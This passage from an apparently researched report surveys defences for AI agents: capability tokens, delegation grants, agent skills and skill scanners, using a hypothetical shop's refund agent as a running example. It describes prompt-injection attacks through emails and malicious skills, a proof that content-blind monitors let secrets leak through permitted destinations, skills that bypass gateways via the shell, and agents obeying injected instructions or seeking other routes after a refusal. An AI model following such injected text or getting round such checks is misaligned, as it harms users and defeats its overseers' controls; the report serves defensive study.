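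Tying a token to an identity stops a thief from using it elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an instruction injected into the agent, which acts under the agent's own identity. The only protection in that case is the token's narrow permissions. The tests used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### A new token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a token for each tool call. The agent proposes an MCP call and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks whether the policy permits that purpose, whether the agent has already obtained any permissions the call depends on, and whether the call would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and sending messages outside. It also refuses a protected argument whose value appears only in untrusted text. If all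 the checks succeed, the policy engine signs a token, which a separate gateway verifies before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once.

The argument check would stop the unverified refund, because the new account number appears only in the customer's email. Delegation is less flexible than in the kettle example because a child token must keep its parent's action and resource, and its budget limits the number of calls, not the amount spent. The kitchen agent could give a worker a token with less time and fewer calls, but not one limited to a single order and $40.

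Each agent also has a trust score that falls by 30% after every refused or anomalous call. By default, an agent loses its write permissions after two such calls and the rest after three. This contains an agent that keeps testing the limits, but it might also let a stranger disable the shop's agent with an email that provokes three refusals.

On AgentDojo, the results were:

| Model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
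|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Progent stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o completed only 59.6% of user tasks under attack because Progent's model-written policies often left out legitimate arguments and so blocked them.

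The comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, since its developers wrote a policy for each part of the benchmark after reading the tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules about particular attacks. They ran each test once and didn't test it against attackers who adapt to the defence. AgentDojo involves no delegation, so these figures mainly reflect the checks made before AgentCap issues a token. In separate scenarios, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen a delegated token's permissions or reuse it in another session.

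### Purposes, labels and destinations

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on where a sub-agent may send data. In its example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract. The main agent asks a sub-agent to format the summary, but the contract contains a malicious clause instructing the sub-agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside address.

A DelegateGuard grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and the remaining delegation depth. The worker's grant lets it transform confidential contract text and send it only to the user. A monitor outside the model therefore blocks anything the worker tries to send to the outside address. The worker also cannot create a helper with access to that address, because a child grant cannot permit anything its parent does not.

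Tran-Truong and colleagues put injected instructions into 45 simulated workflows. One small open model attempted the attacker's action in 42 of them and another in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Its design guarantees this result, because each attack used an unlisted destination, a child grant wider than its parent or a revoked token.

A fixed list of approved destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard in several of the tests. Tokens did better in ten other cases. In five, the worker tried to finish a task after the user had cancelled it, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the fixed list allowed them.

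### Leaks through a permitted destination

In a longer test with 45 attacked conversations, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to nine. All nine came from the same workflow, in which the agent's job is to review code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and post a comment that outsiders can read.

Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that monitors like theirs cannot prevent such leaks. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of the data. If an active grant permits a destination that outsiders can observe, there is always some way to send a secret there with the monitor's approval. The proof is short:

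1. Take a harmless message that the monitor allows the agent to send to that destination.
2. Replace its text with the secret, and leave the holder, purpose, labels and everything else the monitor considers unchanged.
3. The monitor receives the same inputs as before, so it makes the same decision and allows the message.
4. An outsider reads the secret.

The second step assumes that the labels stay the same when the text changes. This is true if the secret has a label that the agent may send to that destination, as the security flaw did, or if the agent can leave a label off. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted software labels the data, but the monitor in these tests relied on labels that the worker itself declared. Reliable labels would stop the agent from posting a customer record in a code review, but not from posting too much about the flaw.

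The shop has the same problem when it replies to customers. Its agent must be able to email whoever wrote in, and that person may be the attacker. The leak from Claude Cowork also went through a permitted destination that was open to an attacker, Anthropic's own domain.

Checking the content can close the gap, but a crude check blocks useful work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a filter that stopped every message containing the secret. Nothing leaked, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks, because most of those tasks involved sending confidential data to someone entitled to it. They recommend using tokens to control who may send data where, and adding a separate content check only for destinations that outsiders can observe. The shop could also keep other customers' records away from the agent that writes replies, so it has less to leak.

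### Services that expect an account key

Few existing services accept tokens like these. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the agent framework LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limits the authority that one agent passes to another. MCP's authorisation rules also provide no way to narrow a grant at each handover between agents, and many servers don't apply them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

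Macaroons can work with OAuth, which many services already use. Madden (2024) describes an implementation in which caveats narrow an OAuth token's scope or lifetime, and the earliest expiry time applies. But Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

The shop's payment company accepts only an ordinary key, so the shop can put a broker in front of it. The broker keeps the key and accepts tokens with narrow permissions from agents, much as Claude Code's proxy does with GitHub credentials. An agent could still use the shell to bypass the broker if the shell could read a copy of the key. Hardy saw similar trouble in systems that added capabilities to older access controls, and thought they sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

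### Taking authority back

A program can revoke a token that another program already holds if the token gives access only to a forwarder, a small intermediary that passes requests to the real resource. When the program that created the forwarder switches it off, the token still exists but no longer works, either for the original holder or for anyone who received it later. Many researchers believed this kind of revocation was impossible. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs to an analysis that considered only which programs had access to what.

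The old belief is more accurate for tokens that are just strings of data, such as macaroons, because a holder can copy them undetected. Birgisson and colleagues list four remedies: very short lifetimes, caveats that require recent proof, a central record of revoked tokens, and splitting a credential so that it works only with another part obtained at the time of use.

A central record is the most direct remedy for agents, because a worker may start its task after the user has cancelled it. DelegateGuard keeps such a record and checks the whole chain of grants before each action, but agents can do nothing if the record is unavailable. Short token lifetimes avoid that dependence, but the kettle worker's token would remain valid until 10:15 regardless of what the manager learned at 10:05. Revocation cannot recover a refund that the shop has already paid.

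### The first grant

A model can choose the later grants in a chain fairly safely, since each can only narrow the one before it. The first grant has no parent to compare it with. In the shop, for example, someone has to decide whether the main agent needs a $500 ceiling when most orders cost much less.

Tran-Truong and colleagues measured what happens when that decision is wrong. They left the monitor unchanged and added one outside address to the first grant, as a developer might do for convenience. Successful attacks rose from 0 to 30 out of 45. Mistakes such as omitting the permission to send data or setting too broad a purpose let no attacks through but blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

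Only the extra address was likely to go unnoticed, because it didn't block anything. DelegateGuard's design therefore requires confirmation from the user, or a company rule, before a first grant can include a new outside destination.

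## Why skills fall outside tool policy

An agent's first grant can name the tools it may use, the orders it may refund and the amounts it may pay. It does not cover the instructions the agent will follow, many of which now come from skills. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex, and that public marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills.

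### How an agent loads a skill

A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, reference documents and templates. With the tool's name simplified, a SKILL.md file for the shop might be:

```text
---
name: clear-complaints
description: Refunds customers with open complaints.
  Use when asked to clear the complaints backlog.
allowed-tools: Read issue_refund
---

1. List the orders that have an open complaint.
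2. Skip any complaint that no employee has examined.
3. Refund the others in full and close each case.
```

The lines between the dashes form a header, and the instructions come after it. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description in the header and sets no format for the instructions. To save space in the model's context, an agent loads a skill in three stages:

1. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
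2. If the model decides that a skill fits the task, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md, ideally less than 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens the folder's other files or runs its scripts only when the task requires them.

Without its second step, this example would be the harmful skill that refunds unexamined complaints. Its header would be exactly the same.

The refund tool is code on a server. The model has to request it by name, with arguments, and the harness or a gateway can refuse. A skill is text that the agent reads. It affects which tools the model requests, in what order and with what arguments. A runtime can refuse to load the skill, but once the text is in the model's context, every later request comes from the agent. Ronacher (2025), in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, points out that a skill adds no tool definitions. The agent keeps the shell and the other tools it already had,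 and learns how to use them better. A policy of rules about tools therefore has nothing to match against the skill.

### Where checks on tools miss a skill

Loading a skill often requires no special tool call. In the simplest design described in *adding skills support*, Agent Skills' guide for developers, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. OpenAI's prompt for Codex, quoted in Willison (2025), also tells the model to open the file. A policy that lets the agent read a folder therefore lets it load any skill in that folder. The Agent Skills guide also recommends exempting skill folders from permission prompts, because otherwise users would have to approve each extra file.

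Some runtimes do run a check when an agent loads a skill. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, loads skills through a separate tool called `activate_skill`. According to Google's *Agent Skills*, the user sees a prompt with the skill's name, its purpose and the folder it will make available. Claude Code has a Skill tool, and administrators can write rules that allow or deny particular skills. These checks control which skill the agent loads, but not what it does afterwards. The agent may also be able to bypass them. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the Skill tool rejects any skill that isn't on the developer's list, but Anthropic notes that the agent can still reach the skill's files through the file reader and the shell.

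Projects downloaded from the internet can include their own skills. The guide recommends loading these only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Existing agents generally give a project's skills priority over the user's skills of the same name, so an untrusted project could otherwise replace a skill the user relies on.

Once loaded, the skill's text sits in the same context as the operator's instructions, and any tool call it prompts carries the agent's credentials. The refund server receives the same token whether the request began with the manager, a skill or a stranger's email. A gateway therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "this skill may read complaints but not pay refunds" unless the runtime tracks which skill led to each call. That is difficult because a session may load several skills, and their instructions usually stay in the context after the task that needed them.

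Running the skill in a separate sub-agent would give it a clearer identity. Claude Code supports this, but the skill's own header can select the type of sub-agent, which determines the sub-agent's tools and permissions. A careful author can use this setting to limit mistakes, but a malicious author can choose a type with broad access.

Approval has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what they grant. Users typically approve a skill after reading its description and perhaps its instructions. The open standard doesn't tie that approval to a particular version, so it still applies if an author or an attacker later changes the skill. Claude Code loads changes to many skills even during a session.

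Scripts are harder to check than instructions. When a skill directs the agent to run a script, the agent runs it and receives the output, but the model may never read the code. A shell rule can allow or refuse the command that starts the script. Once started, the script has whatever permissions the session gives its commands, which a sandbox can limit as it would for any other program. Li and colleagues note that the same skill can run in isolation through Anthropic's API and with the user's full permissions in Claude Code. The damage a skill could do therefore depends on where it runs as well as on its instructions.

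A skill can also lead the agent to bypass the MCP gateway. According to *@skills* (2026), Cloudflare, Expo, Stripe and Sentry each offer a command-line program and a skill that shows agents how to use it, as an alternative to an MCP server. This suits coding agents, almost all of which have a shell. For the shop, it would turn the shell detour into a documented way of making payments. The program would send its requests directly to the payment company, so the MCP gateway would receive no tool call to check. To regain control, the shop would have to keep the payment key away from the shell or route the program's requests through a broker that checks them.

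### What `allowed-tools` does

The `allowed-tools` line in the shop's skill grants permission, although it looks like a restriction. The specification defines it as a list of tools "that are pre-approved to run" and labels it experimental, noting that support may vary between agents. Willison (2025) described the specification as tiny and "heavily under-specified", and gave this field as one of two examples.

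In Claude Code, the line `allowed-tools: Read issue_refund` in a skill would let the agent read files and issue refunds without asking the user. This approval ends when the user sends another message, but the skill's instructions stay in the context. The agent can also use tools that the line omits, subject to the usual permission rules, so a skill that leaves out the shell can still direct the agent to use it. Anthropic explains that rules denying a tool, or requiring Claude Code to ask first, override the skill's list.

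Claude Code has another field, `disallowed-tools`, which does remove tools while a skill is active. It is not part of the open standard, and the skill's author sets its value. It can prevent accidents, but a malicious author would leave it out.

The skill's author also writes the `allowed-tools` field, so a skill can remove some of the prompts that would protect the user from it. Claude Code applies the field to a project's skills even when it runs unattended in a folder that nobody has marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way and advises users to read the field before running Claude Code on a project. Companies can use a managed setting to make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

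A Claude Code skill can also contain shell commands that run before the model reads its instructions. Claude Code inserts their output into the text, for example to supply a list of recent changes. It doesn't ask the user to approve these commands. Outside auto mode, it cancels the skill if the permission rules don't already allow them, but the skill's `allowed-tools` field can grant that permission. In a project skill, one author can therefore write both the command and its approval, unless company rules prevent it.

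Support for the `allowed-tools` field has also changed. Anthropic's earlier documentation for its development kit stated that the field had no effect there, and Li and colleagues cited this as evidence that runtimes treated it differently. The current documentation states that developers can use it in the kit. If a developer relied on the old behaviour, a skill may now skip prompts it used to trigger.

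### What 6,309 skills could do

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's authority its skills use. It examines 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp (3,947) and ClawHub (2,362). The sample leaves out the most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and those that nobody uses, so the results don't describe the marketplaces as a whole.

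A model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could make an agent do. Half the skills showed evidence of using a shell. About 35% could read files, 31% could change files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. The model found all three parts of the lethal trifecta in 628 skills.

The scan flagged 5.4% of the sampled skills as suspicious or malicious. It also gave each skill an exposure score based on how far the skill's powers reach. Among skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 appeared benign and 315 did not. A marketplace that screens only for malice would therefore approve most of the powerful skills. Many of them may need that power, since a skill for publishing software can hardly work without running commands and using the network.

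Few authors used `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 skills, of which 770 listed any tools. They compared each list with what the model had inferred from the files:

| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list left out something the skill could do | 457 | 59% |
| The list included something the skill did not appear to need | 304 | 39% |
| The list matched | 166 | 22% |

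The first two rows overlap because 157 skills had both errors. Omissions affected 88% of the lists on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. Both rates exclude credentials and environment settings, which the field cannot express.

An author who omits a tool hasn't broken a rule, because the format doesn't require a full list, and the usual prompts for that tool stay in place. An unnecessary entry can do more harm by removing a prompt. Both errors make the field unreliable as a list of what a skill can do. Studies of phone apps and browser extensions found that developers usually requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference from skills to enforcement, since a phone app cannot use a permission it never requested, whereas a skill can use tools that its author didn't list.

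The study relies heavily on the model's labels and had no independent set of correct answers to check them against. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, only 84% received the same verdict. They also read 140 apparently benign skills in full and found no malicious ones, which supports the harmless verdicts but doesn't test the labels for shell or network use. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and the researchers have not released the full results.

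An agent also ran almost every skill in a sandbox, but usually only once and without a comparison run that left the skill out. These runs recorded shell use for 518 skills, about one in twelve. That count could be far too low, because a single run exercises only some of what a skill can do. The shell use could also reflect the agent's own habits, since in a smaller group with comparison runs, the agent used the shell every time even without the skill. The runs also recorded reads of environment settings for exactly 518 skills, so both counts may come from how the researchers tested one batch.

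### Harmful instructions in SKILL-INJECT

Attackers have already spread malicious skills through marketplaces. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills to steal credentials, and another in July that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. They found no mandatory security review at the major marketplaces.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents follow a harmful instruction inside an otherwise useful skill. The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 combinations of a task and an injected instruction. In 76 combinations, the instruction is one that no agent should follow, such as destroying data or installing malicious software. The other 126 use instructions that could be proper or harmful depending on the setting. The attacker could always change SKILL.md, and in some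 tests could also add a script or change the description. The tests used Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI with models from 2025.

Attack success rates for the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 15.9% of them and GPT-5.2 followed 18.3%. Trying five positions in the file usually raised the attacker's chance of at least one success. When the harm depended on the setting and the agent had no further guidance, the rates ranged from 41% to 79%.

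Attacks succeeded more often with a script than with written instructions alone. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for attacks that depended on the setting, and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. The model often ran the script without reading it first.

The dependence on setting is what makes these attacks hard to recognise. A skill might direct an agent to copy every edited document to an outside server. If the company uses that server for backups, the agent should comply. If a stranger controls it, the same instruction leads to theft. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by adding a company policy to the agent's prompt that either authorised or forbade the action. Averaged over three models, the agents carried out the instruction at these rates:

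| Policy in the prompt | Attacker changed only the instructions | Attacker also changed the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

An agent that applied the policy perfectly would have scored 0% in the second row and 100% in the third. The agents responded to the ban, but they still broke it about a quarter of the time and often refused an action the company had authorised. Changing the description helped the attacker, probably because the model receives the description at the start of the session, before the user's task.

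The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's injection counts differ between its tables, and newer models may resist these attacks better. But the attacks were simple, and a determined attacker could tailor one to a particular agent.

Many existing defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, which is difficult when the whole file is instructions. Designs such as CaMeL also depend on the plan coming from a trusted source, normally the user's request. If CaMeL's planner never reads the skill, it cannot follow the skill's procedure. If it does read the skill, the skill's author helps write the plan. The shop could reasonably accept this for a skill its own staff wrote and reviewed, but not for one it had just downloaded.

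### The dispute over skills and MCP

Developers disagree about how much skills should replace MCP. Willison welcomed skills in October 2025 with a post titled *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*. By that December, Ronacher, a programmer, had moved all of his MCP connections to skills. His MCP connection to Sentry, an error-tracking service, had taken up about 8,000 tokens as soon as it loaded, whereas a skill needs only a short summary until the agent uses it. Some MCP servers also changed their tools without warning, which made his instructions for using them out of date.

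Ronacher now prefers to have the agent write its own tools as skills. If one breaks or needs a new feature, the agent can change it. This is convenient for one programmer, but it makes central control harder because an agent can change its tools without review. A company may also struggle to find all its skills. *@skills* counted 54 different project folders where 75 agents look for them.

david.coffee's *I Still Prefer MCP Over Skills* accepts that skills are good for sharing knowledge and explaining existing tools, but argues that MCP is better for giving a model access to services. Sean Lynch, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, sees MCP's main advantage in keeping the login process out of the agent's context, and possibly out of the harness. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, describes companies in which one team runs the official MCP servers and other teams build agents that use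 them. This gives the company one place to govern access to its data.

Lynch identifies a real risk with skills that use command-line programs. If a program's key is stored where the shell can read it, a malicious skill can steal the key. But a company can avoid this without MCP by keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox, as Claude Code on the web does with its GitHub credential. Central MCP servers give a company control only if its agents cannot reach the same services another way.

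Skills and MCP can also work together. AAIF's *A deep dive into the keynote by Pedro Rodrigues* reports that Rodrigues, an engineer at the database company Supabase, called them "the two halves of a working agent". In the shop, a skill could explain how to assess a broken kettle while the refund server checks the payment. The shop could easily change the skill without altering the server's rules. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an MCP server that delivers the skills themselves and blocks tools not covered by the skills an agent has loaded.

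### Whether skills really escape policy

The strongest objection to the claim that skills escape policy is that they give an agent no new authority. Li and colleagues point out that a skill can direct the agent to take any action the agent's session permits, including actions the skill doesn't declare. But it cannot make an action succeed if the session doesn't permit it. If the shop's shell has no network access and no payment key, a skill cannot use it to pay refunds.

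Checks on actions also keep working after a skill loads. According to Google's *Core concepts*, Gemini CLI compares every tool call with its policy. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that can block an action before it runs, even if a skill prompted it. ScopeGate would refuse a refund to an unverified account whether a skill, an email or the model's own mistake led to the request, so it doesn't need to detect that the agent has loaded a skill.

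The claim is more accurate for controls that depend on a person's attention. If a person would normally have to approve each refund, a skill can use `allowed-tools` to remove that step unless a stricter rule overrides it. The claim is also accurate for checks that inspect only the command that starts a script, because they leave the sandbox to limit whatever the script does after that.

The harmful skill gets past ScopeGate for a different reason. The check runs correctly, but the skill's refunds satisfy every rule in the policy. They would also pass if a manager typed the instruction by mistake. The policy omits the crucial condition that an employee must have examined the complaint. A refund server that required proof of this, for example through a macaroon's caveat, would refuse the payment without inspecting the skill.

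A tool-policy rule works when its condition can be stated in advance and checked against reliable records. Many skills contain procedures that nobody has turned into rules, which is partly why people write them as text. In *ToolFence*, a model writes a policy for each task without reading the skill, so a harmful skill cannot influence the policy. But if a useful skill calls for a step that the request doesn't imply, the policy may block that step. Letting the model read the skill would solve this problem, but it would also let the skill's author influence the policy meant to limit the skill.

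## Permissions and checks proposed for skills

A company can limit the harm from skills by reviewing each skill before anyone installs it, requiring the skill to declare the permissions it needs, or restricting the agent's actions while the skill is active. A reviewer has to predict what an agent will do with the skill's instructions. A run-time check avoids this prediction because it applies to the agent's actual request, but it requires some way to tell whether the task calls for that action.

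### Review before installation

In March 2026 Red Hat advised companies to read the code of skills from untrusted sources or scan it for malware, and to review every new version. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) present SIGIL, a loader that compares each skill with the reviewed version and refuses to load it if anything has changed. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) extends this check to the other code a skill depends on. These systems ensure that the agent gets the skill the reviewers approved, but reviewers can still approve a skill they should have rejected.

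Large marketplaces depend on automated scanners, many of which look for known malware or risky patterns in code, such as a script that reads a password and then contacts a server. But a skill can do harm without containing any code, and pattern matching cannot distinguish an instruction to copy files to an outside server for backup from one meant to steal them.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. In a group of test skills that expressed their attacks in plain language, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with fixed rules alone and 96.8% when it also used a language model. NVIDIA's SkillSpector went from 11.8% to 64.5%. Across all the test skills, the most accurate scanner was skill-vetter, a set of review instructions that a coding agent follows. It missed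 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones.

Malicious skills are so rare that a scanner with those error rates would block mostly harmless ones. If 0.3% of a marketplace's skills were malicious, as the automated review at the marketplace ClawHub reports, the scanner would block more than 20 harmless skills for every malicious one. The most common reason for false alarms was access to credentials or local settings, which many useful skills need. For example, one skill that made phone calls for the user was blocked because it sent its key to the service that had issued it.

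Scanners that use a language model often detect a threat and then dismiss it or rate it too low. Across three models, dismissals accounted for 151 of the 177 misses by one such scanner, skill-vetter. Better prompts can partly fix this. They improved skill-vetter's average accuracy in eight of nine tests.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

If one scanner is unreliable, a marketplace can run several. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser searches text and code for risky patterns, and SkillSpector uses a model to assess the instructions and the powers a skill declares. ClawHub then gives each skill a verdict:

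| Scanner | All skills flagged | "Suspicious" skills flagged | "Malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 by all three. SkillSpector flags so many skills that it could never overlap much with the others. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer comparison because they flag similar numbers, and they agreed on just 6.5% of the skills that either one flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for every pair.

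The scanners disagree largely because they check for different things. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly uses the user's login to copy their meeting notes to local files. ClawHub judged the same skill clean. Both results are reasonable, because the skill is powerful but does not hide what it does. Readers cannot tell from the table which scanner is most accurate, because ClawHub's verdicts come from a model that was given the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues recommend using the scanners together and testing skills in a sandbox, although they concede that sandbox tests take a lot of resources to run on a whole marketplace.

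Reviewing skills one at a time also misses harm that arises only when an agent combines them. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), skills that carried almost no risk of one type of attack when used alone led to attack success rates above 33% when used together.

### SkillGuard's permission manifest

If a skill declares its permissions, the runtime can enforce them after the skill has been reviewed. In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field only removes permission prompts and does not limit which tools an agent can use, although Red Hat recommends it for that purpose. *SkillGuard* proposes an enforceable permission manifest for skills, modelled on the one in every Android app.

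SkillGuard divides permissions into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own ecosystem of tools and sub-agents. Each entry in a manifest names a capability and an effect, which is to allow the action, ask the user to confirm it, or deny it. Entries can also have constraints. A manifest for the shop's refund skill might look like this:

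```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "clear-complaints", "version": "1.0" },
  "permissions": [
    { "capability": "file.read",
      "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["complaints/"] } },
    { "capability": "shell.execute",
      "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "external_api.call",
      "effect": "confirm",
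      "constraints": { "arguments": { "tool": "issue_refund" } },
      "description": "Refund complaints an employee has examined" },
    { "capability": "web.post",
      "effect": "deny",
      "fallback_msg": "This skill does not send data to websites." }
  ]
}
```

When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to the session's rules, which already contain the company's baseline policy. The user's approvals during the session are a third source of rules. A priority number on each entry settles conflicts between entries. Manifests use the same format as the baseline, so a company has to make sure that a skill's author cannot set a priority above the company's own.

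Suppose the agent wants to refund a complaint that an employee has examined:

1. The harness runs a hook that receives each tool call before it happens.
2. SkillGuard translates the call into the capability `external_api.call` and finds the matching entry.
3. The effect is "confirm", so the user can allow the refund once, allow such calls for the whole session, or deny it.
4. The manager allows it once, and the refund tool runs.

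Now suppose someone has added a script to the skill that supposedly backs up complaints but posts customers' addresses to a website. The manifest allows the shell, so SkillGuard has a second model read the command and the script to work out which capabilities they need. That model identifies `web.post`, which the manifest denies, so SkillGuard blocks the command. It also blocks the command if the analysis fails. This protection depends on the model understanding the script, so the shop should still run the script in a sandbox without network access.

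The manager would see an ordinary prompt for the unverified refund and would approve it if they didn't check the account. The manifest doesn't stop the harmful skill either. Its description mentions examined complaints, but that text is only for people to read, and SkillGuard does not check it against the shop's records. If the manager had allowed refunds for the session, the agent could pay every open complaint without another prompt.

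### SkillGuard's results

SkillGuard's developers first checked whether their list of permissions was broad enough. They read 1,260 marketplace skills and found 1,408 mentions of resources such as files and web pages, of which the list covered all but one. They then tested the defence with injected skills from SKILL-INJECT. Each agent faced 50 attacks that blended into the skill's normal instructions and 50 obvious ones. The table shows each rate without and then with SkillGuard:

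| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but many still succeeded. The tests automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so the improvement came from blocking actions the manifests did not permit. According to the developers, the attacks that succeeded typically used permissions the skill needed. In one, an email skill forwarded the whole inbox, which requires the same permissions as sending a single message. The developers suggest listing the permitted web addresses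 in the manifest, much as DelegateGuard's grants list destinations.

SkillGuard increased token use by an average of 24.7%. Its effect on speed depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, and its runs became 43% shorter, while Codex looked for another way to proceed and took almost twice as long.

The tests also assumed a trustworthy manifest. Two of the researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill, before the attack was added. This represents an attacker who can tamper with someone else's skill but cannot change its manifest. An attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest, and can declare every permission the attack needs. SkillGuard then helps only if the company's baseline forbids the action or a person notices the request.

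### How SkillScope decides what a task needs

Even an honest manifest covers everything a skill might do, which is more than any single task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work that tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks to see last week's graph, the skill's instructions also call for the agent to collect network settings and command history and to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to share it.

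SkillScope looks for such actions before the skill goes into use:

1. It converts the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions, showing which ones lead to or supply data for others.
2. A model selects actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose, and writes realistic user requests that would trigger them.
3. SkillScope runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the selected action removed.
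4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

For a user request p, an action a is over-privileged if:

not Authorised(a, p) or Unnecessary(a, p)

Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the others. It then found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills, or nearly 10%. In 84% of those skills, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, where a scanner that reads only code would not find it.

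SkillScope rewrites the skill so that each of these actions has a condition, such as sending the report only if the user asks for that, because deleting the actions would break tasks that need them. In tests on the 95 skills, the number of over-privileged actions across all tasks fell from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the actions were deleted. The tests appear to reuse the requests from which SkillScope derived its conditions, so it might do worse on new ones.

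Many of the conditions are sentences in SKILL.md that work only if the model follows them, although Wu and colleagues call this approach enforcement. In some of the remaining failures, the agent missed the condition among the skill's other instructions. A company that wants a firm limit could use SkillScope's findings to write rules for a system such as Progent, which checks each tool call in ordinary code.

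SkillScope would probably leave the shop's harmful skill unchanged. A request to clear the complaints backlog seems to authorise refunds, and the task would fail without them. SkillScope looks for steps that should not be there, and this skill is harmful because a step is missing.

### Running a skill in a separate context

A runtime can also load a skill into a sub-agent instead of the main conversation. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a sub-agent has its own context, system prompt, tool access and permissions. The skill's text therefore stays out of the main agent's context and can't influence that agent's later tasks.

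Running a skill in a sub-agent keeps its text separate, but if the sub-agent has the same tools and credentials as the main agent, a malicious skill can still do everything the main agent could, and the refund server cannot apply different rules to the two agents. The agents may also share files, and the sub-agent's answer returns to the main agent as text that may contain further instructions.

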